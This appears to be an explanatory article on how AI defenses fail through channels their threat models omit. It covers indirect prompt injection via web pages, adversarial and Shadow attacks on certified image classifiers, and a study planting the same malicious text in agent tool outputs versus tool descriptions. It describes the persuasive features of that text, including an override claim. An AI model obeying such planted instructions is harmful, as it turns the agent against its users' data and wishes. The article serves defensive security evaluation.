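# Threat model coverage gaps: how AI defenses fail through channels they never considered

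## What a threat model is and three ways a defense can fail

A threat model is a statement of what a defense protects, from whom, and which routes and abilities its designers assume an attacker will use. Engineers first wrote threat models for ordinary software, and developers now also write them for AI systems such as image classifiers, chat assistants and agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for instance to send email or open a web page). No defense stops every conceivable attack, so the threat model specifies which ones the defense should stop. A threat model has a coverage gap when it omits a route of attack that the designers never considered. An attack by that route can succeed even when the defense works as designed.

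*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses for machine learning, treats the threat model as part of the defense. The threat model sets the conditions under which the defense should hold and what the designers guarantee under them. It describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goals can be narrow. For example, someone attacking a malware detector wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has little use for the reverse. The guide's default is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and to keep secret only small, replaceable things such as a key. The attacker's capabilities need a limit, because no defense against manipulated inputs can work if the attacker is free to rewrite the model.

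Suppose a developer builds a chat assistant that can open web pages. The developer worries that users will ask for help with something dangerous, so they add a filter that reads every message a user types and blocks suspicious ones. Web pages reach the model unfiltered. A channel is any route by which an attacker's influence can enter a system or information can leave it. This assistant has at least two incoming channels, the message box and the web, and the filter covers only the message box. The filter's specification is its designer's promise about which attacks it should stop, under which assumptions, and how often. In this case, the designer might promise that at most one in a hundred attempts typed into the message box gets through.

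Those typed attempts are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give a user help that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists techniques such as role-play and the use of encodings that the model can read but that its safety training never included.

The web pages expose the assistant to prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions planted in content and follows them against its user's wishes. For example, an attacker posts a page containing a passage that tells any AI opening it to pass on the user's private data. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the assistant reads the passage and obeys it. This can work because language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. NIST calls this form indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, users themselves type text meant to override the application designer's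 instructions. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a paper on defending agents, makes the same distinction based on whether the attacker controls the task itself or something the agent reads while doing an innocent task.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, define a threat model for indirect injection. They want to protect the agent's consequential actions, such as payments and sent messages, and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. They trust the developer's standing instructions and, by default, whatever the user types. They treat web pages, tool results, files, emails and stored memory as untrusted. The attacker they assume controls at least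 one untrusted channel, knows the defense and can tune an attack to it, but cannot touch the model's parameters or the layer that enforces the rules.

That is nearly the opposite of the chat filter's threat model, whose author distrusts the user and overlooked the web. A defense built for one may do nothing in the other. Narisetty and colleagues state their assumptions because, they write, "disagreements about defense effectiveness are often disagreements about the model". They also acknowledge a weakness in their own approach, which is that someone may trick a user into pasting in hostile text that is then labeled as trusted.

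A developer may overlook the web without ever deciding to, perhaps because the filter was built before the assistant could browse. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide for engineering teams, advises modeling the system as it really operates rather than the simplified version in the design documents. According to Microsoft, many teams find that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

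### The three failures

Let M be the set of attacks that the threat model covers. An attack includes its channel, so the same words count as two attacks if one person types them into the message box and another posts them on a web page. Write d(a) for the success rate of attack a against the defense as designed, and b(a) for its success rate against the defense as built. The designer promises a limit e on the success rate, so that b(a) ≤ e for every a in M. For the chat filter, M is everything an attacker might type and e is 1%.

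An implementation bug is a fault in the code that makes the defense behave differently from its design. For some attack a in M, b(a) > e even though d(a) ≤ e. For example, a coding mistake could make a filter designed to read whole messages stop after the first page of text. Fixing the code makes the promise hold again.

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense, and it stays inside M. The code may match the design perfectly, but d(a) itself is above e. Someone has found a way to phrase requests so that the filter scores them as harmless. The promise was false from the start, and the designer's tests missed the counterexample.

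In a coverage gap, the successful attack lies outside M, while b(a) stays at or below e for every attack inside M. The passage on the web page is an example. It never went through the filter, and the claim about typed messages still holds.

Because e is above zero, one successful attack proves little. If e is 1%, a jailbreak that works once in a hundred tries is within the promise. But e is a rate per attempt, so an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts at 1% each gets through at least once 63% of the time. The promise also has to hold for every attack in M, not just on average over a sample of them. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or thousand trials are enough to estimate an average, but that the worst case usually can't be computed exactly. A system that fails once in a billion random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of showing that failure in a million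 tests, but an adversary will search for it deliberately.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, draws part of this distinction for reliable computer systems. It notes that a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification was inadequate. It divides the shortcomings of fault-tolerance mechanisms in the same way: either the mechanism has a flaw with respect to the faults its designers assumed, or the faults that occur differ from the assumed ones. Bugs and adaptive attacks both belong to the first category, but separating them is useful in AI security because their remedies differ. A bug needs a patch, an adaptive attack needs a new design, and a coverage gap needs a defense somewhere else.

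Carlini and colleagues hold that people who publish attacks should claim to have broken a defense only if the attack falls within M. Suppose a designer claims that a defense for an image classifier withstands any change to a picture whose L2 size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values) is at most 1.5. A researcher then fools the classifier by changing each pixel value by less than 0.1 across the whole picture. Such changes can easily add up to an L2 size above 1.5. Carlini and colleagues write that the result is useful because it shows that the defense may be of limited use in practice, but that it "is not a break of the defense". That verdict is fair to the designer, but people who rely on the classifier are still exposed to the attack.

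*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) precisely defines security for AI agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted and have a monitor that allows or denies every tool call. It compares each agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor, but a model that never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if every leak it has is one the twin has too. Dongol proved or refuted this for 25 example agents with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Each verdict holds only for a stated kind of attacker, defined by what the attacker can observe, how the attacker can make the model obey, and what an obeyed instruction can do.

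In one example, a user, Alice, approves the exact wording of a reply, and each approval is good for one message. A hostile email tells the model to send Alice's private data instead. The monitor allows that call only if the private data are identical to the approved reply. The agent is provably secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, because that attacker receives the same single message whether or not the data match. If the attacker can also see when each step happens, the agent is provably insecure, because a reply that comes one step early reveals that the private data match it. The two results differ only because the second threat model includes timing. Dongol also lists what the framework leaves out, including other side channels (leaks through by-products of a computation), hostile text in tool descriptions, and attacks that make an agent act without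 leaking anything.

### The replay test

After a successful attack, an investigator can test which kind of failure occurred by sending the same attack through the channel the threat model covers. If the defense stops it there, the failure was one of coverage.

For the chat assistant, this means copying the planted passage from the web page into the message box, keeping the model, task and settings unchanged, and repeating the trial often enough to compare the success rate with e. If the filter blocks the passage, the filter works but was applied in the wrong place. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which identical bytes were placed in one of two channels and everything else was held fixed.

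If the passage also gets through the message box, the defense is failing inside M as well, and comparing the code with the design will show whether a bug caused that failure. There is still a coverage gap, because the web page was outside M, but extending the same filter to web pages would not have closed it.

The test can mislead when a text's authority depends on its channel. "Send my latest invoice to this address" is a legitimate request if the user types it, but an attack if it appears on a web page. The filter should allow the typed version, so letting it through doesn't show a fault. A better replay would move the text from the web page to a channel that has the same authority and that the defense monitors, such as incoming email if the developer filters it. Other attacks, such as one that uses the timing of Alice's reply, have no counterpart in the modeled channel because they can't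 be typed into a message box.

A defense's scope is harder to determine when its specification is unwritten or consists only of "refuse harmful requests". That instruction leaves unclear whether a request on a web page or in a photograph of a handwritten note counts. If the scope is decided after an incident, a developer can exclude any embarrassing attack and a critic can include any attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, claims about a defense tend to be either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. The next best evidence of the intended scope is what the developer built and tested. If the message box is the filter's only input, and every test case came through it, then typed messages were the working threat model, even if the announcement promised more. Where even that evidence is missing, calling a failure a "coverage gap" is a judgment that people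 can reasonably dispute.

The answer also depends on whose specification the investigator uses. Avižienis and colleagues describe hierarchies of security policies, with one for a company, another for a department, and another for a single computer. The web-page attack is a coverage gap for the filter, but if the company told customers that the assistant browses safely, the same attack violates what the company promised about the product.

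### Assumption coverage

David Powell, a researcher at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, gave the underlying idea a number in a 1992 paper on fault-tolerant computing, the craft of building systems that keep working when parts of them break. Designers of such systems must assume something about how a part will behave once it has failed. Assumption coverage, in the definition that Freiling and Armknecht, in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, quote from the 1992 paper, is the probability that this assumption proves true in practice, given that the part has failed. In lecture slides twelve years later, Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, put it more generally. With X for the design's assumptions:

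Pr(system works) = Pr(system works, given X) × Pr(X) + ε

Proofs and laboratory tests measure Pr(system works, given X), which is how well the design performs when its assumptions hold. Pr(X) is the assumption coverage. The remainder ε is the chance that the assumptions fail but the system works anyway. If ε is negligible, Pr(X) limits how often the system can work, so a flawless design whose assumptions hold 90% of the time works 90% of the time.

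Powell's example is a group of computers that back each other up. If a failed computer goes silent (a crash), two are enough to survive one failure. If a failed computer may do anything, including sending wrong messages, it takes four. Powell plots the case of computers that last five years on average and a mission of ten hours, so each computer has about a 0.023% chance of failing during the mission. If 99% of failures are crashes, the two-computer design fails in about 4.6 missions per million, nearly always because one computer failed in some other way. Adding a third computer, so that the group can survive two crashes, raises this to about 6.8 per million, because one more machine can fail in a way the design does not cover. The four-computer design fails in about 0.3 per million.

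A broader assumption doesn't always make a system more reliable, though. If 99.99% of failures are crashes, the two-computer design has about 0.1 failures per million missions, fewer than the four-computer design. Broader assumptions require more parts and complexity, which bring failures of their own. AI agents face a similar tradeoff. As Dongol remarks, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, but it prevents the agent from doing its job.

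The same sum works for attacks. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed through the chat assistant's watched channel, the message box, and 60% succeed through the unwatched channel, the web, where the model ignores the other 40% of planted instructions without help from the filter. If 10% of attacks arrive by the web, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. In Powell's terms, the assumption that attacks come through the message box has a coverage of 90%, the filter stops 99% of attacks when the assumption holds, and ε is the 4% of all attacks that arrive by the web and fail anyway. The share of attacks that fail is therefore 0.9 × 99% + 4% = 93.1%.

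An attacker who may choose the channel has no reason to care about the average. That attacker takes the web and gets 60%.

| Success rates by channel | Average, with 10% of attacks by the web | Attacker chooses the channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message box 1%, web 60% | 6.9% | 60% |
| Message box 0.1%, web 60% | 6.09% | 60% |
| Message box 1%, web 30% | 3.9% | 30% |

Making the filter ten times better lowers the average from 6.9% to 6.09% but doesn't change the chosen-channel figure, which is the maximum over the channels and which Sakib and colleagues call worst-surface risk. Halving the success rate on the web reduces both figures far more. The chosen-channel figure applies only if the attacker can reach the unwatched channel. An attacker can easily post a web page but may struggle to get a particular person's assistant to open it.

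Which column deserves attention depends on whether the threat reacts to the defense. Freiling and Armknecht, reporting on a 2019 seminar discussion between specialists in fault tolerance and in cryptography, note that engineers can often measure how frequently components fail, and that the protective mechanism doesn't affect how well those assumptions hold. Installing a backup computer, for example, doesn't make the first one fail in a worse way. In security, an expert usually sets the assumption about the attacker and has to keep checking it, because attackers can change their behavior without warning, including in response to the defense. The 10% in the example is an assumption of this kind. If attackers learn that the web is open and half of all attacks move there, the average rises to 30.5% with no change to the filter or the model.

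Developers may be slow to defend the channels that attackers move to. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts attacks and defenses by the layer of the system they act on, and finds that defenses cluster at the layers where attack research clusters and are missing where there is none. It also includes a theorem, true almost by definition, that a defense confined to one layer has zero coverage against an attack confined to another. The clustering is more informative because it shows where people have put their effort, and it suggests that the next improvement will often go to a channel that already has a filter.

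## Image classifiers with proven robustness to small changes only

Certified image classifiers come with an exact, proven guarantee, which prevents most disputes about whether the defense met its specification. An attack that beats a correctly built classifier therefore almost certainly falls outside the threat model.

An image classifier assigns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier choose the wrong label. In 2013 researchers showed that they could change the label of a correctly classified photograph by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

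The standard threat model grew out of that discovery. In it, the attacker receives an ordinary picture and may change it by at most a distance r. Researchers usually measure this distance by the L2 size introduced above, which combines the changes across the whole picture, or by the L∞ size, the largest change to any single pixel value. Every attack uses the same channel, the picture itself, so any gap in this threat model is a kind of change to the picture that it doesn't cover.

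The early defenses kept breaking, which is how researchers came to insist on testing with adaptive attacks. Some of them turned to proofs instead.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing was the first method to give such proofs for large photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it guarantees. The method starts from any classifier, called the base classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Two pictures that differ slightly produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't come out very differently. The certified radius is

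R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

No change with an L2 size below R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) can alter the winning label. Here s is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, pA is the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of the image the winning label, and pB is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

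The proof considers the worst case, which is the most fragile base classifier that still gives the winning label with probability pA. With two labels, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d then lowers the winning probability from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a change of size 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, so the label stays the same. A change of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%, and the label can change.

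Cohen and colleagues also proved that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee that the label stays the same for changes larger than R. For any such change, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB for which the label changes.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a value that pA very probably exceeds, and it takes pB to be at most 1 − pA. If the estimate for pA is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1%. The guarantee covers only wrong labels, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the radius, push the vote close to even and make the classifier abstain much of the time.

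On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best classifiers correctly labeled 49% of test pictures with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The share fell to 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

### Changes outside the radius

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by 8 levels each. Moving a picture slightly can change it far more. Suppose someone shifts a 224×224 color photograph a little to one side, and the root-mean-square change is 0.05 per value (about 13 levels). The picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the L2 size of the change is 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. That is about thirty times the radius of 0.64, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift. To stay within 0.64, the root-mean-square change would have to be less than half a brightness level.

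Adding more noise doesn't raise the certified radius enough to cover the distance. With s = 1 and 100,000 copies that all receive the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8.

The replay test can be made exact here by blending 3% of the shifted picture with 97% of the original. This shrinks the change to about 0.58, which is inside the certified radius, so a true certificate guarantees that the blend keeps the original label. If the full shift still changes the label, the failure is a gap in the certificate's coverage.

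Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much rotations and shifts can reduce a classifier's accuracy. They tried 775 combinations on each test picture, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's size. The attack counted as a success if any combination produced a wrong label. Ordinary classifiers' accuracy fell from 76% to 31% on ImageNet and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Ten random tries per picture were enough to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20%.

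These classifiers had no certificates, but one was defended against small changes by adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. In this case, the attacked pictures had L∞ changes. The defended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to 6%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell to 1% with the defense and 26% without it, so the defense made things worse.

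The usual attack software missed most of these failures. It follows the gradient of the classifier's error, which works well for small pixel changes. But on CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier kept 63% accuracy under this attack, compared with 3% under the exhaustive search. A tester who relied on the usual software would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness to the new kind of change.

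Engstrom and colleagues then added rotations and shifts to the threat model. They trained on the worst of ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each picture, and at test time they took a vote over several such copies. Accuracy under the exhaustive search rose to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

### Valid certificates for wrong labels

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack on certified classifiers. The attack drops the limit on the size of the change and penalizes whatever would make the change conspicuous, such as rough texture or a shift in color balance. The resulting change tends to look like soft, natural lightening and darkening. The attack searches for such a change that makes the base classifier give the same wrong label to nearly all the noisy copies. Smoothing then returns the wrong label with a large certified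 radius.

The less restricted form of the attack succeeded on every test picture for which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. The table compares the average certified radii of the unaltered and attacked pictures.

| Pictures and noise level | Unaltered | Attacked, with a wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, s = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, s = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, s = 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
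| ImageNet, s = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, s = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, s = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels came with the larger radii. On ImageNet, their radii were barely larger at the lowest noise level and not larger at the others, so an unusually small radius might have raised some suspicion there.

The attack also worked on a different kind of certificate, which bounds how far an L∞ change can spread through the layers of a network. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, nine small CIFAR-10 models gave correct, certified labels to an average of 28% of unaltered pictures and wrong, certified labels to 33% of the attacked ones.

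Ghiasi and colleagues note that these certificates are "still technically correct". The formula for R doesn't use the true label. It depends only on how consistent the base classifier's votes are. If a classifier labeled every picture "cat", its certificates would be as large as the procedure allows, and all of them would be true. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that get both the right label and a large enough radius. Calculating it requires knowing the right labels, which the user of a deployed classifier doesn't.

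A certificate is also centered on the picture the classifier receives. If an attacker has already altered that picture, the certificate covers the altered picture and its close neighbors. Suppose the original is certified with the correct label at radius R₁, and the altered version is certified with a wrong label at radius R₂. Both certificates can be true if the pictures are at least R₁ + R₂ apart, and a change of size 19.4 is easily large enough.

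Certificates can even help an attacker by showing which changes are too small to fool the classifier, so the attacker can skip them. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses certificates this way and finds the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks.

### Attacks that the designers had not seen

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how far robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. They trained 48 classifiers on attacked pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on attacks that included simulated fog, simulated snow, warping and changes made inside the JPEG compression format. The attacker could tune each of these, for example by choosing the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. On their scale, 100 means that a classifier does as well as the best ones trained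 against that attack. The unforeseen score is the average score on six attacks that are neither L2 nor L∞.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | L∞ score | Unforeseen score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
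| L∞ and L2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

A defense can provide some robustness outside its threat model. Training on L2 changes alone raised the unforeseen score from 14.0 to 50.7. But L∞ training beyond a moderate strength raised the L∞ score while lowering the unforeseen one, and a team that measured only L∞ robustness would have mistaken this for progress. Adding a second kind of attack to the training doubled the computation compared with L2 training and gained 0.2 points.

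*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* describes the successor benchmark, which has eighteen new attacks, and reports a range of techniques that improve the results. Such a benchmark is limited because an attack stops being unforeseen once developers can download it and train on it. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on their six attacks.

### Was the small-change rule worth studying?

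Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that the threat model had little to do with security. They counted well over fifty papers with essentially the same rules, in which the attacker gets a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers create their own images instead of altering ones they are given.

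Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known MNIST defense that nobody had broken under its own L∞ constraint, despite many attempts. They changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on how much. The digits stayed perfectly legible, but the defense's accuracy was 0%.

Their other objection is that the defense can weaken security elsewhere. An attacker who can submit any picture can keep trying unaltered ones until the classifier errs, and many defenses make such errors more common. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supports this with a comparison of 186 defended classifiers and ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures, whereas the best ordinary classifier mislabels 0.5%, so an attacker who submits pictures at random finds an error about thirteen times as often. Part of that difference comes from the design of the networks. Compared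 with ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design, the defended ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on which of four tests was used.

Supporters of the small-change model reply that a precisely defined problem lets researchers tell whether they are making progress. Carlini and colleagues concede that the model is highly limited and doesn't match real threats well, but they value its clear definition. They add that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who can make small changes too. *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the 186 classifiers, rests on the same reasoning, and its 2020 paper describes this kind of robustness as "necessary but not sufficient".

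Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both the critique and the reply, had helped introduce the small-change measure as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged in 2018 that it hadn't. The measurements by Engstrom and Kang mostly support that judgment, although the L2 results show some carryover. The reply is a sound defense of basic research, but it gives companies no reason to treat a certificate as protection against real attackers.

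A threat model can also overestimate the attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that published attacks often assume unlimited, unnoticed access to the model, while researchers expect defenders to fix everything inside the model. A real system could detect the burst of queries that many attacks need. Detection would help less against rotations and shifts, which often succeed within ten tries.

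### Work on several or unknown kinds of change

Researchers have extended smoothing to other changes, including certain image transformations and patches (small areas that the attacker controls completely). Each certificate covers only the family of changes specified in its theorem, so coverage grows one family at a time.

Progress on the original problem has slowed, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes a plateau in *RobustBench* results in recent years. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier labels only 75% of pictures correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The 2025 paper attributes the plateau partly to the distance measure, which treats changes in all directions alike and applies the same limit to every picture. A measure that took each picture into account could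 allow a large but harmless change and forbid a smaller one that alters what the picture shows.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) adds natural noise to pictures that already carry adversarial patches, and checks whether detectors trained on some patches recognize others. These tests are closer to what a deployed classifier would face, but they don't prove robustness, and the certificates still cover only the changes their designers specified.

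## The same malicious text in a tool's output and in its description

Before an agent uses any tools, the software around the model gives the model a plain-language description of each one, for example that it sends an email to a given address. The model compares the user's request with these descriptions, chooses a tool and writes a call to it. The software runs the tool and returns the output, such as the text of a web page or a list of bank transactions, to the model. An attacker can plant instructions in either the description or the output.

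Most prompt-injection tests plant malicious text only in tool outputs. That is a sensible place to start, because anyone who can post a web page or send an email can get text into some tool's output, while changing a tool's description requires control of the tool itself. But people tend to assume that a model that resists malicious text in outputs will resist it everywhere. Sakib and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2026.

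### One text in two places

The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in four suites of tasks: banking, Slack messages, travel and an office workspace. Each trial combines a user's request with an attacker's goal. A program then checks the final state of the simulation and the log of tool calls to see whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

Sakib and colleagues gave the agent a tool that the attacker controls. In half of the trials, they added a malicious text to the tool's output, and in the other half they added exactly the same text to its description. The text says that the tool will return corrupted results unless the agent first completes an extra step, which is the action the attacker wants. The requests, the tools and the success check stayed the same. They ran 6,830 trials on thirteen models from six developers.

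Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of trials when the malicious text was in a tool's output and 74.6% when it was in the tool's description. GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable to text in outputs (54.9%) than in descriptions (6.8%). Across all the models, the success rates were closer, at 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions.

A buyer choosing the safer of two models would often choose differently depending on whether the test put the malicious text in tool outputs or in tool descriptions. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%) the model that looked safer on outputs looked less safe on descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would reverse, and the 95% confidence interval of 39.7% to 52.6% includes 50%. Gemini-3-Flash accounts for 11 of the reversals and GPT-5.4 for another 5. Without those two models, 19 of the remaining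 55 pairs (35%) reverse.

A model's weaker channel tends to stay the same from one kind of task to another. Sakib and colleagues picked each model's weaker channel from its results in three suites and checked the choice against the fourth. They were right in 76.9% of cases. Always choosing outputs would have been right or tied in 65%, so the improvement is modest. Guessing a model's weaker channel from the results of other developers' models did worse than always choosing outputs.

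The experiment varies only where the text appears, but position also changes what the text means. An instruction to do something before running the tool makes more sense in a description than in the output of a tool that has already run. The model may also see the text less often in outputs, because it sees the description in every trial but sees the output only if it calls the attacker's tool. By itself, a low success rate for outputs doesn't show whether the model resisted the text or seldom called the tool.

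Sakib and colleagues also ran a small replication outside AgentDojo, testing four models on four simple scenarios, with five repetitions of each. The attack on Gemini-3-Flash again succeeded only through descriptions (100% of trials, compared with 0% through outputs), and GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable through outputs (100%) than descriptions (50%). Llama-3.3-70B had been far more vulnerable through outputs in AgentDojo, but in the replication the attack succeeded more often through descriptions (75%) than outputs (25%). The channel through which a model is more vulnerable can therefore depend on the test setup as well as on the model.

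### How much a test of outputs alone misses

With two channels, worst-surface risk is the larger of a model's two success rates. Sakib and colleagues calculate it for each of the four suites, average the results and subtract the model's average success rate for outputs. The difference is how much a test of outputs alone underestimates the risk.

| Model | Outputs | Descriptions | Underestimate, in points |
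| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 29.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 0 |
| Mean of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% | 9.1 |

Hardly any of the models have an underestimate close to the mean of 9.1 points. The median is 1.4 points, and five of the thirteen models have an underestimate of zero because outputs were the weaker channel in every suite. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 contribute about four fifths of the total, and without them the mean falls to 2.1 points.

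Some of the remaining underestimate is probably due to chance, because taking the larger of two measured rates tends to select one that random error has raised. GPT-4o has the median underestimate, and all of it comes from the travel suite, where 18 of 35 attacks succeeded through descriptions and 16 of 35 through outputs. It would have been zero if two fewer attacks had succeeded through descriptions or two more through outputs.

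So for most of these models, a test of outputs would have given roughly the right level of risk. But it would have badly underestimated the risk for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, the two models a cautious buyer would have chosen. They were the only models with attack success rates below 10% on outputs, and both were well above 10% on descriptions. One would expect this pattern if their developers had trained them against the usual tests, but Sakib and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

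Testing only descriptions would have been worse, because the average worst-surface risk was 46.5%, 15 points above the average for descriptions. If a tester can test only one channel, outputs are the better choice on this evidence.

All these figures come from one malicious text. A real attacker would write a different text for each channel, so the true worst-surface risk could be considerably higher. Sakib and colleagues tested several variants of the text in tool descriptions, using models that were vulnerable to attacks there. The full text succeeded in 42.2% of trials. Removing any one of its persuasive parts, such as the urgent tone or the claim to override other instructions, raised the rate to between 46.7% and 58.3%. The instruction without any persuasion succeeded in 21.7% of trials. These variants all come from the same template, and a differently designed attack might favor the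 other channel.

### Defenses on both channels

Sakib and colleagues then tested three defenses that come with AgentDojo. The first repeats the user's request to the model to keep it focused on the task. The second, spotlighting, puts markers around tool outputs so the model can distinguish them from instructions. The third, a tool filter, first inspects the tool descriptions and then withholds some tools from the model. The last column of the table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

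| Defense | Attacks through outputs | Attacks through descriptions | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

In their introduction, Sakib and colleagues write that repeating the request and spotlighting "substantially reduce attack success on tool outputs" but leave tool descriptions exposed. Their results support this for repeating the request. It stopped about two fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded through outputs, and none of those through descriptions. But spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on outputs by only 0.7 points, even though nobody had adapted the malicious text to evade it.

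By the replay test, repeating the request seems to have a coverage gap, because it helps when the malicious text is in a tool's output, the channel that benchmarks use, but does nothing when the text is in the tool's description. Spotlighting failed even on tool outputs, which it was built for, so extending it to descriptions would probably achieve little. Telling a model to ignore instructions in a tool's description would also be awkward, because the model needs that description to know how to use the tool.

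The tool filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends heavily on which channels the tester counts. For attacks in tool outputs, the filter prevents 10.4 percentage points more than repeating the request does, but the agent completes 45.8 points fewer tasks. For attacks in tool descriptions, the filter prevents 54.6 points more. A team that tested only outputs would have good reason to reject the filter and wouldn't know it was giving up this protection against attacks in descriptions.

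The defense test covered only three models and the banking suite, and those models were unusual. Without a defense, attacks on them succeeded 18.1% of the time through outputs and 51.1% through descriptions, compared with averages of 38.7% and 36.4% for all thirteen models on banking. Three other models might have shown a much smaller gap between the channels. Attacks through descriptions succeeded slightly more often under the first two defenses than with no defense, but the increases are too small to show that those defenses do harm.

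### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

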